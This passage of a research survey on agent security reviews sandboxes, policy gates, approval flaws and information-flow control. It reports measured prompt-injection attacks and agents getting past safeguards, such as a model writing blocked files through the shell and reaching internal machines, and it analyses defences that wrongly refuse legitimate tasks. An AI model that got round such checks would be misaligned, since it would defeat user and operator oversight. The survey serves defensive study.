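Moving the check into the harness removes this randomness, but the harness has to apply the check on every route to the resource. Li and colleagues tested this on three command-line coding agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. In some runs they replaced the model with a script that issued fixed tool calls, to see what the harness blocks regardless of what a model does. In others they used a real model, GPT-6.1 Sol, and repeated each test five times.

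Gemini CLI's file tool blocked writes outside the project folder, even in the mode that skips approval prompts. But in that mode the agent could still write there through its shell, a tool that runs typed commands. The real model wrote the forbidden file through the shell in all five runs, in four of them after the file tool had blocked the write. No attacker was involved, and the model was trying to finish its task.

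Network access followed the same pattern. The web-fetching tools in Claude Code and Gemini CLI checked which machine they were contacting, but a shell command in either product, or in Codex CLI, could reach an internal machine without that check. Codex CLI's agent reached one this way in five of five runs and Gemini CLI's in one of five, while Claude Code's never tried. All three products ran the same model, so Li and colleagues think the difference probably comes from the instructions and tools each product gives it.

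The products check access tool by tool, while an operating system checks everything a process (a running program) does. In Anderson's terms, the products' checks are not always invoked, and they are not always tamperproof. With approvals switched off, each agent could rewrite its own settings file, although Li and colleagues did not test whether the product then obeyed the new settings.

These results overstate the exposure of someone who keeps the default settings, because a user who turns off approvals has chosen to have fewer barriers. By default, Codex CLI confines file writes with a sandbox in the operating system's kernel, and Claude Code asks the user for approval. The tests cover particular versions of the products, run without their interactive screens. They show whether a barrier exists, not how often an attacker would get past it.

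Li and colleagues examined how 116 operating-system mechanisms carry over to agents. They found 11 intact and 65 missing, and classed 26 as "degraded" and 14 as "mutated". A degraded mechanism exists, but its protection depends on the model's cooperation or on a check that another route avoids, as when a check works for one tool and not the next. They consider this the most dangerous category because the system appears protected. A mutated mechanism works differently enough for the usual reasoning to fail. For example, resuming a saved session restores text, where an operating system would restore the state of a program.

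Seven of the 11 intact mechanisms are ordinary functions, such as reading a file. The other four are protections, including sandboxing and hooks, and all four act at the boundary between the agent and the machine. The missing protections belong inside the agent, and a sandbox around it doesn't supply them. There is no limit on how much memory or how many files a task may use, no general way to reverse a series of actions that stopped halfway, and no lower level of privilege for actions that originate in untrusted text.

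Li and colleagues based most of the map, 84 verdicts, only on their analysis of documentation and design. They ran experiments on another 25 mechanisms, which confirmed 16 verdicts, made 7 more precise, and changed 2 from "missing" to "degraded". A verdict of "missing" means that they found no counterpart, and the next version of a product could add one.

### What a sandbox stops

Pirch and colleagues attacked four open-source assistants that run on the user's machine and accept add-on skills. OpenClaw is the most popular and has no sandbox by default. IronClaw is a security-focused rewrite that runs many of its tools in small sandboxes. Nanobot has a short codebase and an optional sandbox, which the researchers switched on, as the documentation recommends. Nvidia's NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside a sandbox with a network filter.

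The researchers designed 16 attacks in five categories and counted an attack as successful if it reached its goal in any of three tries. Some attacks rely on features that IronClaw or Nanobot lacks, so the totals differ.

| What the attack tested | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over what tools execute | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Separation between users, skills and memory | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
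| Protection of the host and the agent's own files | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Control over outgoing communication | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Protection of logs | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| All successful attacks | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

The most useful comparison is between OpenClaw and NemoClaw, which is OpenClaw inside a sandbox. The sandbox stopped five of the 16 attacks, four against the host or the agent's own files and one on outgoing communication. It stopped none of the attacks that crossed from one user, skill or piece of memory to another, because those take place entirely inside the sandbox, where all users' data is kept together. Every assistant also sent unsolicited messages to outsiders. An assistant has to be able to send messages, and a sandbox that allows access to the messaging service also allows the unsolicited ones.

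The main tests used Qwen3.5-122B, an openly available model that complied with most of the attacks. When Pirch and colleagues repeated them with GPT-5.5 and two Gemini 2.5 models, IronClaw's results hardly changed, but several attacks on OpenClaw failed unless adapted. OpenClaw's result of 16 out of 16 therefore partly reflects the compliance of the model used. A model that refuses more often would give OpenClaw's users more protection, but they could lose it when the model changes.

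Sandboxes also interfere with legitimate work. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a container or virtual machine confines a tool's useful effects along with its harmful ones. An isolated copy is little help if the agent is supposed to edit the user's real files. A sandbox around a whole tool server avoids this problem but applies one fixed policy to every task.

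Adam and colleagues observed Claude Haiku 4.5 leak a private key without any attacker involved. A user asked the agent to set up a new project by copying a configuration file from an old one, and later asked it to publish the project on GitHub. The file contained the key, so publishing the project leaked it. Copying the file and publishing the project were both legitimate actions. A fixed sandbox could have prevented the leak only by cutting off the network, and Adam and colleagues expect users to disable such a sandbox quickly because they need the network for other things.

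Adam and colleagues' own design puts the check inside the tool. The tool's developer wraps each operation that affects the outside world, such as writing a file, in a small sandbox that receives its own settings with every call. The same tool can then write to the project folder for one request and to a temporary folder for the next. A program analyses the tool's code to confirm that every such operation is wrapped. Adam and colleagues have tried the design on one real tool server. The design depends on developers adding the sandboxes and on some other system supplying the right policy for each request.

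### A policy gate and a sandbox, measured separately

Few studies show how much protection comes from rules on tool calls and how much from isolation. Rashidi's survey includes five papers that propose isolation and six that propose access control, but none of the eleven compares its mechanism with the other kind on a common benchmark. Jing's experiment compares the two by adding one to the other and measuring the difference.

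In Jing's system, a planner proposes an action, and a policy gate with 17 rules allows it, refuses it or asks for approval. An executor runs the actions the gate passes, and an auditor reviews the record afterwards. The gate accepts either a shell command or a structured request. A structured request names the type of operation and the full path of every file, so the gate does not have to interpret a command's text.

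The benchmark has 313 cases:

- 54 legitimate tasks
- 74 openly dangerous actions
- 122 bypass attempts, which express a forbidden action in a form that the rules may not recognise
- 31 attempts to alter an approved action or misuse an approval
- 32 faults, such as a missing policy file, to test whether the system then refuses to act

Jing ran eight versions of the system, from no controls to the full set. The attack success rates below cover 117 of the 122 bypass attempts because the other five could not have run on any system.

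| Version | Successful bypass attempts | Refused legitimate tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 98.3% (115 of 117) | 0 of 54 |
| Simple gate on the command's text | 43.6% (51 of 117) | 0 of 54 |
| Full policy layer | 30.8% (36 of 117) | 0 of 54 |
| Full policy layer and sandbox | 7.7% (9 of 117) | 20.4% (11 of 54), corrected to 11.1% (6 of 54) |

The simple gate stopped more than half of the attempts without refusing any legitimate task. The sandbox stopped 27 of the 36 attempts that got past the full policy layer, but it caused every false denial. A forbidden action can be written in many ways, and a rule that checks the text has to anticipate each one. The operating system acts on the file that a command actually touches, so most ways of disguising the command don't matter.

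The false denials arose because the gate and the sandbox had different boundaries. The gate allowed writes to the project folder and the temporary-file area, while the sandbox allowed writes only to the folder in which the session was running. A task that wrote a temporary file could therefore pass the gate and fail at the sandbox. Jing reviewed the 11 refusals and found that 5 were errors in the evaluation, which had treated read-only commands as writes. The other 6 were genuine. Jing recommends giving the two layers the same boundary, which should recover some of these tasks without weakening the gate. But if this is done by allowing writes to more places in the sandbox, some blocked attacks might succeed, and Jing did not test an aligned version.

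Those five errors were possible because Jing did not run all 313 cases in a real sandbox, and took the figures for the last version from a model of how the sandbox should behave. To check the model, Jing ran 94 of the bypass attempts in the real sandbox, which gave a clear result for 66. Five of these (7.6%) had an effect, which is close to the modelled 7.7% only by coincidence. Those five attempts were not the ones the model had predicted, and for the same 66 cases the model gives only 3.0%.

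A direct comparison is better evidence for the sandbox. Jing ran 88 of the attempts both with and without the real sandbox; 45 succeeded only without it, and none succeeded only with it. Five attempts still had an effect with the sandbox on. Three of them deleted files in the folder where the agent was allowed to work, and leftover test files make the fourth unclear. The fifth escaped the sandbox and deleted something outside that folder, because the sandbox restricted writing everywhere but restricted deletion on only one disk volume. So a mechanism with full marks in the audit by Li and colleagues can still have a gap in practice, and only running the attempts exposed this one.

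The headline rate of 7.7% also covers only the disguised actions. Jing gives a separate false-allow rate of 23.0% for the same version, which matches 17 of the 74 openly dangerous cases. As in the prompt test, a request for approval counts as permission in both rates, so a careful person answering the requests would lower them.

Jing, an independent researcher, designed the system, the benchmark and the attacks, and ran everything on one Windows computer. The comparison with models that follow a prompt is weaker than the comparison between versions of the system, because the models and the system were tested on different samples. All versions were tested on the same 117 attempts, except one that accepted only structured requests.

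In the experiment, a programming error also made the gate fail on two kinds of structured request, and it treated each failure as a refusal. The system seemed safer as a result, although part of it had stopped working. An evaluation that counted only blocked attacks would have given the system a higher score because of the error.

### Changes between approval and execution

A check in the right place can still approve one action and let another run. Suppose the gate examines a script and records its approval under the script's name. If the agent changes the script before the executor runs it, the executor finds a valid approval and runs code the gate never examined. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, and it long predates AI. Rashidi finds the same flaw in several parts of agent security, where a system checks a file, a web page or a tool's description once and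 then trusts it indefinitely.

Jing's first version had this flaw because the approval covered the description of the intended action, not the file that would run. In a live test with seven kinds of alteration, two led to the deletion of a decoy file. The revised version computes a digest of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte changes, when the gate approves the file and again just before execution. If the two digests differ, the executor refuses to run the file. With this check, none of the seven altered files ran. The share blocked of the benchmark's 31 attempts to alter an action or misuse an approval rose from 61.3% to 90.3%, and the check caused no false denials among the 54 legitimate tasks.

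An approval also has to expire once the agent has used it. Otherwise an agent with permission to make one payment can make the same payment again. An earlier version of Jing's system blocked only 77.8% of attempts to reuse an approval, and limiting each approval to a single use raised this to 100%. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a gate that converts the proposed action to a standard form, checks that this exact action is authorized, uses up the permission, and lets only that action run.

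European payment rules tie the code a customer enters to approve a payment to the amount and the payee, so changing either makes the code invalid. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) apply the same standard to agents in *Approve What, Exactly?*, arguing that an approval gives real protection only if it comes from somewhere a compromised agent can't access and covers the exact action that will run. They examined ten software frameworks for running agents and could assess the second condition in eight. In four of those eight, the action could still change after approval.

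The approver also needs to read the action that will run. If the agent writes the description, an approver can agree to a harmless summary of a harmful call. Kodathala and colleagues had 15 language models act as approvers, first with the agent's description and then with a description generated by trusted software from the call itself. The share of attacks they caught rose from 30% to 98%. They also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of leftover placeholder text in the test material. No people took part, so the experiment does not show how much the software's description would help a human approver.

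Even approval of an exact command may not cover everything the command does. A build command runs whatever script the project's files specify, so the script could be changed to also download something without changing the command. *Agent Approval Laundering* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared 111 approval records with what the approved commands went on to do. In 40 cases, the record omitted at least one kind of effect, such as writing a file or using the network. Allowing for what a command of that type normally does reduced the number to 17, and adding information from configuration files available before the decision reduced it to 13. A rule that relies only on the record cannot allow a harmless command and refuse a harmful one if their records are identical.

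In a test by Zhang and colleagues, predicting these effects before execution reduced the number that went unrecorded from 10 to 3, but it led to more interruptions. Their policy asked for another approval in 17 of 18 cases, and in 9 of those the command turned out to do nothing beyond what its type implied. A more selective rule asked in only 7 of the 18, but it failed to ask in 2 of the 7 cases where an effect was missing from the original record.

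An approval that covers everything one action sets off can still miss what several actions do together. In the example from Adam and colleagues, leaking the key required two approvals, and both would have been accurate. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes recording where data came from across the whole task and showing the approver what the pending action would complete. When asked to approve publishing the project, the approver would then learn that the folder contains a file copied from elsewhere, which a description of the publishing command alone would leave out.

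## Rules on tool calls, and the legitimate tasks they block

Least privilege is hard to apply to an agent's tool calls because the user's request often leaves out details that a tight rule needs. If a user asks the agent to email a colleague whose address is in an attachment, nobody can put the address in a rule until the agent opens the attachment. Rule designers have handled this missing information in different ways, and their choices largely determine which legitimate tasks the rules block.

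### What a rule contains

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a system that checks every tool call against a list of rules. Each rule has five parts:

- an effect, which is either "allow" or "forbid"
- the name of a tool
- conditions on the tool's arguments, such as a recipient from a fixed list, an amount below a limit or a web address that fits a pattern
- a fallback for refused calls, which can end the run, ask the user or return a message to the agent
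- a priority number

A rule can combine conditions with "and", "or" and "not", for example to allow transfers below a certain amount to either of two accounts.

When the model produces a call, the checker collects the rules for that tool and sorts them by priority, with "forbid" ahead of "allow" when priorities are equal. It then applies the first rule whose conditions match the call's arguments. An "allow" rule lets the call run, and a "forbid" rule triggers the fallback. If no rule matches, the checker refuses the call, following Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. The checks don't use a language model and take about 2 milliseconds per task.

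How a system responds after blocking a tool call affects whether the agent can still complete its task. By default, Progent sends the agent a message that explains the refusal and suggests trying another tool or other arguments. Shi and colleagues tested this on an agent that writes code to answer questions about health records, after an attacker had corrupted its knowledge base to make it delete the database. When Progent blocked the deletion, the agent rewrote its code and answered the user's question. Ending the run would also have saved the database, but the user would have had no answer.

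### A request worked through

In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the actions listed in an email from Alice. The rules change as the agent learns what the task involves.

| Step | What happens | Effect on the rules, or of the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The user makes the request | The agent may search for an email with that sender and subject, and do nothing else |
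| 1 | The agent finds the email, which asks for a summary of recent emails on the user's Slack | New rules allow reading emails, looking up Slack details and sending Slack messages |
| 2 | The agent learns that the user's Slack name is "alice" | The Slack rule now allows messages only to "alice" |
| 3 | The agent reads the 20 latest emails, one of which contains an indirect prompt injection | The rules stay the same |
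| 4 | The misled agent tries to email the inbox to the attacker | The checker refuses, because no rule allows sending email |
| 5 | The agent sends the summary to "alice" | The checker allows the message |

A language model writes the initial rules from the user's request and proposes changes after reading the tools' results. An attacker's text could mislead this model as well as the agent. In the current version of Progent, a solver (a program that settles logical questions exactly) therefore compares each proposed set of rules with the existing one. A change that only removes permissions takes effect at once, but someone must approve a change that adds any. Shi and colleagues call this guarantee "monotonic confinement".

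The solver can identify an expansion but not whether it is legitimate. The new permissions after step 1 came from the text of an email, as would a permission to email the attacker after step 3. An operator can have Progent refuse all expansions, which would have ended this task at step 1, or accept them all, which gives up the guarantee. The operator can also send them to a person for approval, and security then depends on that person's judgement. Only 6% of updates in the AgentDojo tests needed approval, so interruptions would be few. But a task can involve several updates, so the share of tasks that stall when nobody is available could be higher.

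The example also contains a rule that could easily be too narrow. It lets the agent read exactly the 20 latest emails, so if a useful summary needed 30, the agent would have to wait for another approval.

### Progent's results on AgentDojo

The first version of the paper reported that Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 41.2% to 2.2%. The current version reports a fall from 39.9% to 1.0%. Both versions report that Progent maintained utility. The table gives the first version's results, with GPT-4o both running the agent and writing the rules. Each cell shows the figure without a defence, then with Progent.

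| Suite | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 87.5% → 87.5% | 79.2% → 68.1% | 45.8% → 2.8% |
| Slack | 95.2% → 90.5% | 64.8% → 59.0% | 80.0% → 1.0% |
| Travel | 75.0% → 70.0% | 47.9% → 57.1% | 28.6% → 5.7% |
| Workspace | 70.0% → 67.5% | 36.3% → 60.4% | 28.8% → 0.4% |
| All | 79.4% → 76.3% | 53.4% → 61.2% | 41.2% → 2.2% |

With no attack present, the agent completed three fewer of the 97 user tasks with Progent than without it. Under attack, it completed more user tasks with Progent, and Shi and colleagues suggest that blocking the attacker's task lets the agent concentrate on the user's. That gain came entirely from the travel and workspace suites. In banking, the agent completed the user's task in 98 of 144 pairs with Progent and 114 without. This loss doesn't show in the overall figure because the workspace suite supplies 240 of the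 629 pairs.

These results also rely on some hand-written rules. Shi and colleagues gave the agents general permission to use common read-only tools so they could gather information freely. This prevents many false denials, but it would be a poor rule for an agent with access to medical records, where reading alone can expose private details.

Like other gates on tool calls, Progent does not cover what the agent writes in its answer to the user. It also cannot stop an attack that needs only permitted actions, such as one that persuades a shopping agent to prefer one product over equally valid alternatives. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that people make mistakes when they write rules by hand, and that updates to the rules may loosen them after the agent reads planted text. The solver addresses this second problem unless the operator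 accepts expansions automatically.

### When a model writes the rules

Progent uses a model to write the rules for each request, because few people would write them by hand. It instructs the model to restrict an argument only if the request contains the full value, such as a complete email address or account number. This avoids rules based on guesses, but it leaves gaps in the rules that the model can fill only after the task has started.

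Shi and colleagues measured the effect of these gaps by turning updates off. In the Slack suite, the agent completed 20 of the 21 user tasks with no defense. With only the initial rules, it completed 13, because some tasks needed tools that nobody could have inferred from the request. With updates, it completed 19.

In banking, the initial rules were sometimes too broad. A request to pay a bill may not name the payee, so the model leaves the recipient unrestricted, which allows payments to the attacker's account. The attack success rate fell from 9.7% with the initial rules to 2.8% when updates narrowed them during the task.

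Whether updates help depends on the model that writes them. The next table compares six models in that role, with GPT-4o running the agent throughout. Each cell gives the figure without updates, then with them.

| Model that writes the rules | Benign utility | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.1% → 76.3% | 3.8% → 2.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 71.1% → 76.3% | 4.0% → 2.9% |
| o3-mini | 63.9% → 63.9% | 3.2% → 6.7% |
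| GPT-4o mini | 60.8% → 62.9% | 3.2% → 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 60.8% → 64.9% | 2.5% → 13.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 61.9% → 64.9% | 2.1% → 19.4% |

When Llama wrote the rules, updates let the agent complete three more of the 97 user tasks, but 109 more of the 629 attacks succeeded. These tests come from the first version of the paper, which predates the solver check. That check would have held back any update that added permissions. All six models are also old by late-2026 standards.

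Shi and colleagues also tried three adaptive attacks on the update process, with GPT-4o writing the rules. These raised the overall attack success rate from 2.2% to at most 4.0%, although one raised it from 2.8% to 12.5% in banking. Anderson's caution about break-in tests applies here because Progent's own developers designed the attacks.

A developer may know things that a model cannot learn from a request. In Agent Security Bench, the attacker adds a malicious tool to the agent's collection. Rules written by a model reduced the attack success rate from 70.3% to 7.3% in Progent's first version, and to 3.9% in the current one. Most of the failures in the first version involved malicious tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of genuine tools. A hand-written list of trusted tools reduced the rate to zero, because the developers knew which tools they had provided. In the first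 version, benign utility was 72.5% with no defence and 71.0% with the model's rules.

Having a model write the rules also takes time. An average AgentDojo task took 13.25 seconds with Progent. The agent took 4.5 seconds of that, and updating the rules took most of the rest.

### Rules written before the task

The same model can write different rules for the same function. Gong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space*, had a model repeatedly write rules for functions in AgentDojo at its least random setting. The rules' average similarity was 0.76, where 1 means identical. Their structure was fairly stable, at 0.91, but their meaning scored only 0.60. Two people who make the same request could therefore get different permissions, and a developer who corrects a bad rule can't be sure the model won't write it again.

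Gong and colleagues propose preparing the rules while an application is in development and giving every user the same ones. Their system, CSAgent, sorts an application's functions into three levels. Harmless functions always run, dangerous ones always need the user's confirmation, and conditional ones run if the circumstances meet certain conditions. Those conditions depend on the user's intent. One of the paper's examples concerns deleting a file:

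| User's intent | Conditions for deleting the file |
|---|---|
| Clean up temporary files | It is in a folder for temporary files and is old enough |
| Remove a particular file | The user named it, and the system does not depend on it |
| Organise many files | It is a confirmed duplicate or out of date, and a recent backup exists |

In CSAgent, a strong model drafts intents and their conditions from the application's documentation or code, and developers can review the draft. Another model matches each user request to these intents and extracts details such as a recipient's name. Ordinary software then checks the conditions before each action. If the developers did not foresee an intent, CSAgent interrupts the task to ask the user or tells the agent to plan again.

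Gong and colleagues tested CSAgent on AgentDojo, AgentBench (command line) and AndroidWorld (phone apps). On AgentDojo, with DeepSeek-V3 running the agent, CSAgent lowered the average attack success rate from 47.2% to 2.0%, but it also lowered average utility under attack from 53.8% to 35.5%. Both averages weight the four suites equally, regardless of size.

Most of the lost utility came from the Slack suite. CSAgent cut the attack success rate there from 85.7% to zero, but under attack the agent completed the user's task in only 19 of 105 pairs (18.1%), down from 68 (64.8%) without protection. Gong and colleagues had classed local files and calendars as trusted and the web and email as untrusted, and CSAgent blocked actions that relied on untrusted sources. One AgentDojo task, for instance, is to invite a colleague whose address is on her website. An agent that cannot act on that address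 cannot finish the task, even when the website is genuine.

With no attack present, utility under CSAgent fell by an average of 9.3% across the three benchmarks, and by less than 5% on AgentBench and AndroidWorld. The loss would be smaller with a user present. CSAgent is meant to ask for confirmation when a check fails, but Gong and colleagues ended the task at that point, so the figures are closer to what the agent can do with no approvals.

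For comparison, Gong and colleagues built an agent that has a model write rules before every action. On AgentDojo, its average attack success rate was 4.8% and its utility under attack was 33.2%, both slightly worse than CSAgent's. It completed only 5 of 105 pairs in the Slack suite. Progent completed 59.0% of the same suite in its developers' tests, but those tests used a different model, allowed free use of common read-only tools and let the rules widen during the task, so the comparison agent's result doesn't show how well Progent performs.

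CSAgent's reported success in stopping more than 99.36% of attacks is based on the geometric mean of the attack success rates on three benchmarks, which were 2.0%, 0.1% and 1.2%. One very low rate greatly reduces a geometric mean, and the ordinary average is 1.1%. The AgentBench and AndroidWorld tests also involved no attacker. Gong and colleagues paired users' requests with actions that did not match them and counted how often CSAgent detected the mismatch. It missed some mismatches at first and detected all of them after one revision of its rules, but a fair test of the revised rules would need new cases.

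### Rules for systems of several agents

A rule that checks one call's arguments may miss a problem that began with another agent. Suppose one agent reads text messages and another manages the phone's settings. An attacker's message tricks the first agent into asking the second to uninstall an app. The settings agent has permission to uninstall apps, and the app's name is a valid argument, so the call looks normal. This is another case of the confused deputy problem, in which the settings agent is the deputy of the agent that reads messages.

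Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, address it with a system called SEAgent, which checks the route by which information reached a call. It keeps a graph of the users, agents, tools and databases involved in the current request, and adds an arrow whenever information passes from one to another. Every tool has five labels:

| Label | Possible values |
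|---|---|
| What the tool acts on | Local, external, physical |
| What it does | Read, write, execute |
| Sensitivity of the operation | Low, moderate, high |
| Integrity of its output | Trusted, unfiltered |
| Privacy of its output | General, personal |

Each rule specifies a path through the graph, the conditions that labels along it must meet, and whether to allow the call, deny it or ask the user. One published rule denies any call that writes or executes something of moderate or high sensitivity if unfiltered output from an external tool could have reached it. Another denies sending email after the agent has used a highly sensitive tool that returns personal data. This is attribute-based mandatory access control, so existing rules apply to a new tool once it has labels. In the experiments, a language model assigned the labels and people checked them.

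A few rules of this kind can cover many tools, but they are broad. The rule against acting on external data would block the invitation to the colleague whose address is on her website, if inviting someone counts as moderately sensitive. The email rule could stop a user from sending her own medical results to her doctor. Neither refusal would depend on whether an attacker was involved.

When SEAgent prompts the user about a call, the user can refuse it, allow it once or always allow that pattern, which creates a permanent rule. This corrects rules that are too strict for a particular user, but a hasty answer leaves a lasting gap in protection. The two published rules above don't offer this choice because they deny the call outright.

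When no rule matches a tool call, SEAgent allows it and Progent refuses it. SEAgent's default lets through legitimate actions that the rule writers did not foresee, but it gives up the protection of fail-safe defaults. Gong and colleagues criticise AgentSpec, an earlier system that also blocks known risks, for handling unknown ones poorly.

Ji and colleagues also tried to prevent earlier requests from causing false denials of later ones. If a user searched the web and later asked for a photo, a permanent graph would connect the two requests, and SEAgent might report an attack. SEAgent therefore clears the graph and the agents' contexts after each request. When a later request depends on earlier history, a memory component restores the relevant history and its connections.

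SEAgent reduced the attack success rate to 0% on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, another benchmark of indirect prompt injection. Ji and colleagues measured utility on two other benchmarks, one for single agents and one for groups of agents. They report that SEAgent matched an unprotected agent's task success and raised few false alarms in most scenarios. IsolateGPT, an earlier defence that isolates applications from each other, lost up to 34% of task success and raised false alarms in up to 20% of cases on tasks with several tools. SEAgent's attack and utility results come from different tasks, so they do not show how many of AgentDojo's legitimate tasks its rules would block.

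| System | Who writes the rules | If no rule fits | Attack success on AgentDojo | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, first version | People write general rules, and a model writes rules for each request | Refuse | 41.2% → 2.2% | 53.4% → 61.2% under attack |
| CSAgent | Developers and a model, before use | Ask the user or plan again | 47.2% → 2.0% | 53.8% → 35.5% under attack |
| SEAgent | Developers, with exceptions from users | Allow | 0% with SEAgent | Level with an unprotected agent, on other benchmarks |

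### Combinations of tools

Actions that are each permitted can also cause a leak together, as when the agent that Adam and colleagues observed published a private key. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) cites tests of 20 open-source agent applications in which 302 of 365 confirmed vulnerabilities required more than one tool. Before a session starts, the paper's system combines the policies of all the tools that the agent requests, and it refuses the session if the policies conflict.

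For each property, the combined policy takes the strictest value. Data has four levels of classification, from public through internal and confidential to restricted, and the session takes the highest level of any tool in it:

session's level = max(level of the starting data, highest level of any tool)

Similarly, the session can last only as long as the shortest limit allows, and it can run only in network zones that every tool permits. Adding a tool can therefore tighten the policy but never relax it. The system has to check all the tools together, because every pair can share a zone even when the full set shares none. This happens if one tool permits zones A and B, another permits B and C, and a third permits A and C.

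In the system's strict mode, every tool must have clearance for the session's level, so an internal planning tool cannot join a session with a confidential database. The looser mode allows that combination if the results keep the higher classification. In both modes, data above the public level must not reach a tool that sends information outside the organisation.

Schneider and colleagues assigned each of 32 tools one of 16 policies and checked every combination. Of these tools, 22 were modelled on those of a coding agent.

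| Combination | Total | Blocked in strict mode | Blocked in looser mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of policies | 120 | 95 (79.2%) | 51 (42.5%) |
| Triples of policies | 560 | 535 (95.5%) | 339 (60.5%) |
| Pairs of tools, counted in both orders | 992 | 704 (71.0%) | 322 (32.5%) |
| Triples of tools | 4,960 | 4,499 (90.7%) | 2,350 (47.4%) |

The percentages in the first two rows, the study's headline results, are not false denial rates. No agent attempted any tasks for these counts, and each combination counts once regardless of how many people need it. The percentages also depend on how many policies the catalogue has at each level. In the strict mode, 91 of the 95 blocked pairs failed because their levels differed, so the rate would have been much lower if most of the policies had been at one level.

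But some of the blocked combinations are part of ordinary work. The file-reading tools have a confidential policy, while web search has a public one and sends queries outside. A coding agent that has to read a project file and look up documentation would fail in both modes, even if it planned to search first, because the check ignores the order of use. Combining file edits with shell commands would fail in the strict mode. The email policy is incompatible with all the others in both modes, so an agent allowed to send email could not use any other kind of tool to find out what to write.

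A second stage checks the data that the agent actually uses during the session. Schneider and colleagues illustrate it with an agent that reads public documents, queries a product catalogue, runs a script and posts a summary to Slack. The second stage lets the agent finish because all the data is public. Given the same set of tools, the first stage would refuse this session in both modes, because it relies on labels that describe the most sensitive data each tool might handle. The file and database tools have confidential policies, and Slack sends data outside.

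Like Saltzer and Schroeder, Schneider and colleagues would rather a system wrongly refuse an action than wrongly allow one, because people can notice and correct a wrongful refusal. They add that nobody can undo a leak. The strength of this argument depends on who can correct the refusal. Schneider and colleagues want the developers of each tool to write its policy, since they know the tool best. They want a central security team to set minimum standards, since developers tend to prefer permissive rules. The system records which policy caused a refusal, but the developer whose work was blocked may have to persuade another team to change it.

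They also suggest splitting a long task into smaller sessions, each with fewer tools. The agent in the Slack example could write its summary in one session and post it in another. The second session starts at the public level unless someone supplies a higher classification for the summary. Without one, splitting the task would let the agent post the harmless summary, but it would also let it post a summary of a confidential file.

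## Tracking untrusted data, and the legitimate tasks this blocks

Information-flow control labels every piece of data with its source, and a summary inherits the labels of the files it draws on. An agent can then post a harmless summary and hold back a confidential one. The system checks the labels on the data behind each call rather than judging whether a text looks malicious, so an attacker gains nothing by making the text look innocent.

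### Labels and policies

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called FIDES that gives each piece of data two labels. The trust label is "trusted" or "untrusted", and anything an outsider could have written, such as the body of an email, is untrusted. The secrecy label lists the people who may read the data, which for an email are the sender and the recipients.

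Data that comes from several sources gets the most restrictive combination of their labels. If the agent derives *z* from *x* and *y*, then:

- *z* is trusted only if *x* and *y* are both trusted
- readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both documents.

A language model's output is difficult to label because nobody can reliably tell which messages in the context influenced it. FIDES therefore labels the output as if all of them had, so a single untrusted email in the context makes every later tool call untrusted.

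Two policies use these labels to check tool calls:

- Trusted action: a consequential call, such as a payment, may run only if no untrusted data influenced the decision to make it.
- Permitted flow: a call that sends data out may run only if every recipient is a permitted reader of that data.

The permitted-flow policy does not prevent indirect prompt injection. A misled agent could still message a colleague, but the message could contain only information the colleague may read. In the AgentDojo tests, payments and password changes had to satisfy the trusted-action policy, and adding people to a calendar event had to satisfy both policies. An email had to satisfy only one. A user could therefore deliberately send a document to someone outside its list of readers, as long as untrusted text did not influence the decision.

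### One email task

Suppose a user asks an agent to read the top three emails in her mailbox and, if one of them requests a meeting, add the meeting to her calendar. One email proposes a meeting on Friday at three with Alice and Charlie.

An ordinary agent with labels added cannot finish this task under the trusted-action policy. The user's request and the call that fetches the mail are trusted, but the emails are not. Once the emails enter the context, every later decision is also untrusted, so the policy blocks the calendar call even if all three emails are genuine.

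FIDES keeps the emails away from the planner, the model that chooses the tool calls. The harness stores each email in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name, which the planner can pass to another tool without seeing the contents. When a task requires reading the text, a second, isolated model with no tools reads it, and the harness stores its answer in another variable. The software developer Simon Willison proposed this arrangement in 2023 as the "dual LLM" pattern.

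| Step | What happens | Label on the result | Label on the planner's context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The planner receives the user's request | Trusted | Trusted |
| 2 | A tool fetches the emails, and the harness stores them in variables | Untrusted | Trusted |
| 3 | The isolated model answers whether any email requests a meeting | Untrusted, yes or no | Trusted |
| 4 | The planner looks at the answer | Untrusted, yes or no | Untrusted, yes or no |
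| 5 | The isolated model extracts the date, time and guests into a variable | Untrusted | Untrusted, yes or no |
| 6 | The planner calls the calendar tool with that variable | Depends on the policy | Untrusted, yes or no |

After step 4, the planner's context contains untrusted data, so the strict policy still refuses the calendar call. But the harness has restricted the answer to yes or no, so it can't contain an instruction. FIDES records this restriction in the label, and an operator can write a looser policy that accepts an untrusted yes or no but refuses free text. Under that policy, the agent can create the event.

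An attacker can still get a false event into the calendar by emailing a false meeting request, because the details from step 5 are untrusted. The operator could require trusted details as well, but then nobody could complete the task this way, since the date and the guests appear only in the email.

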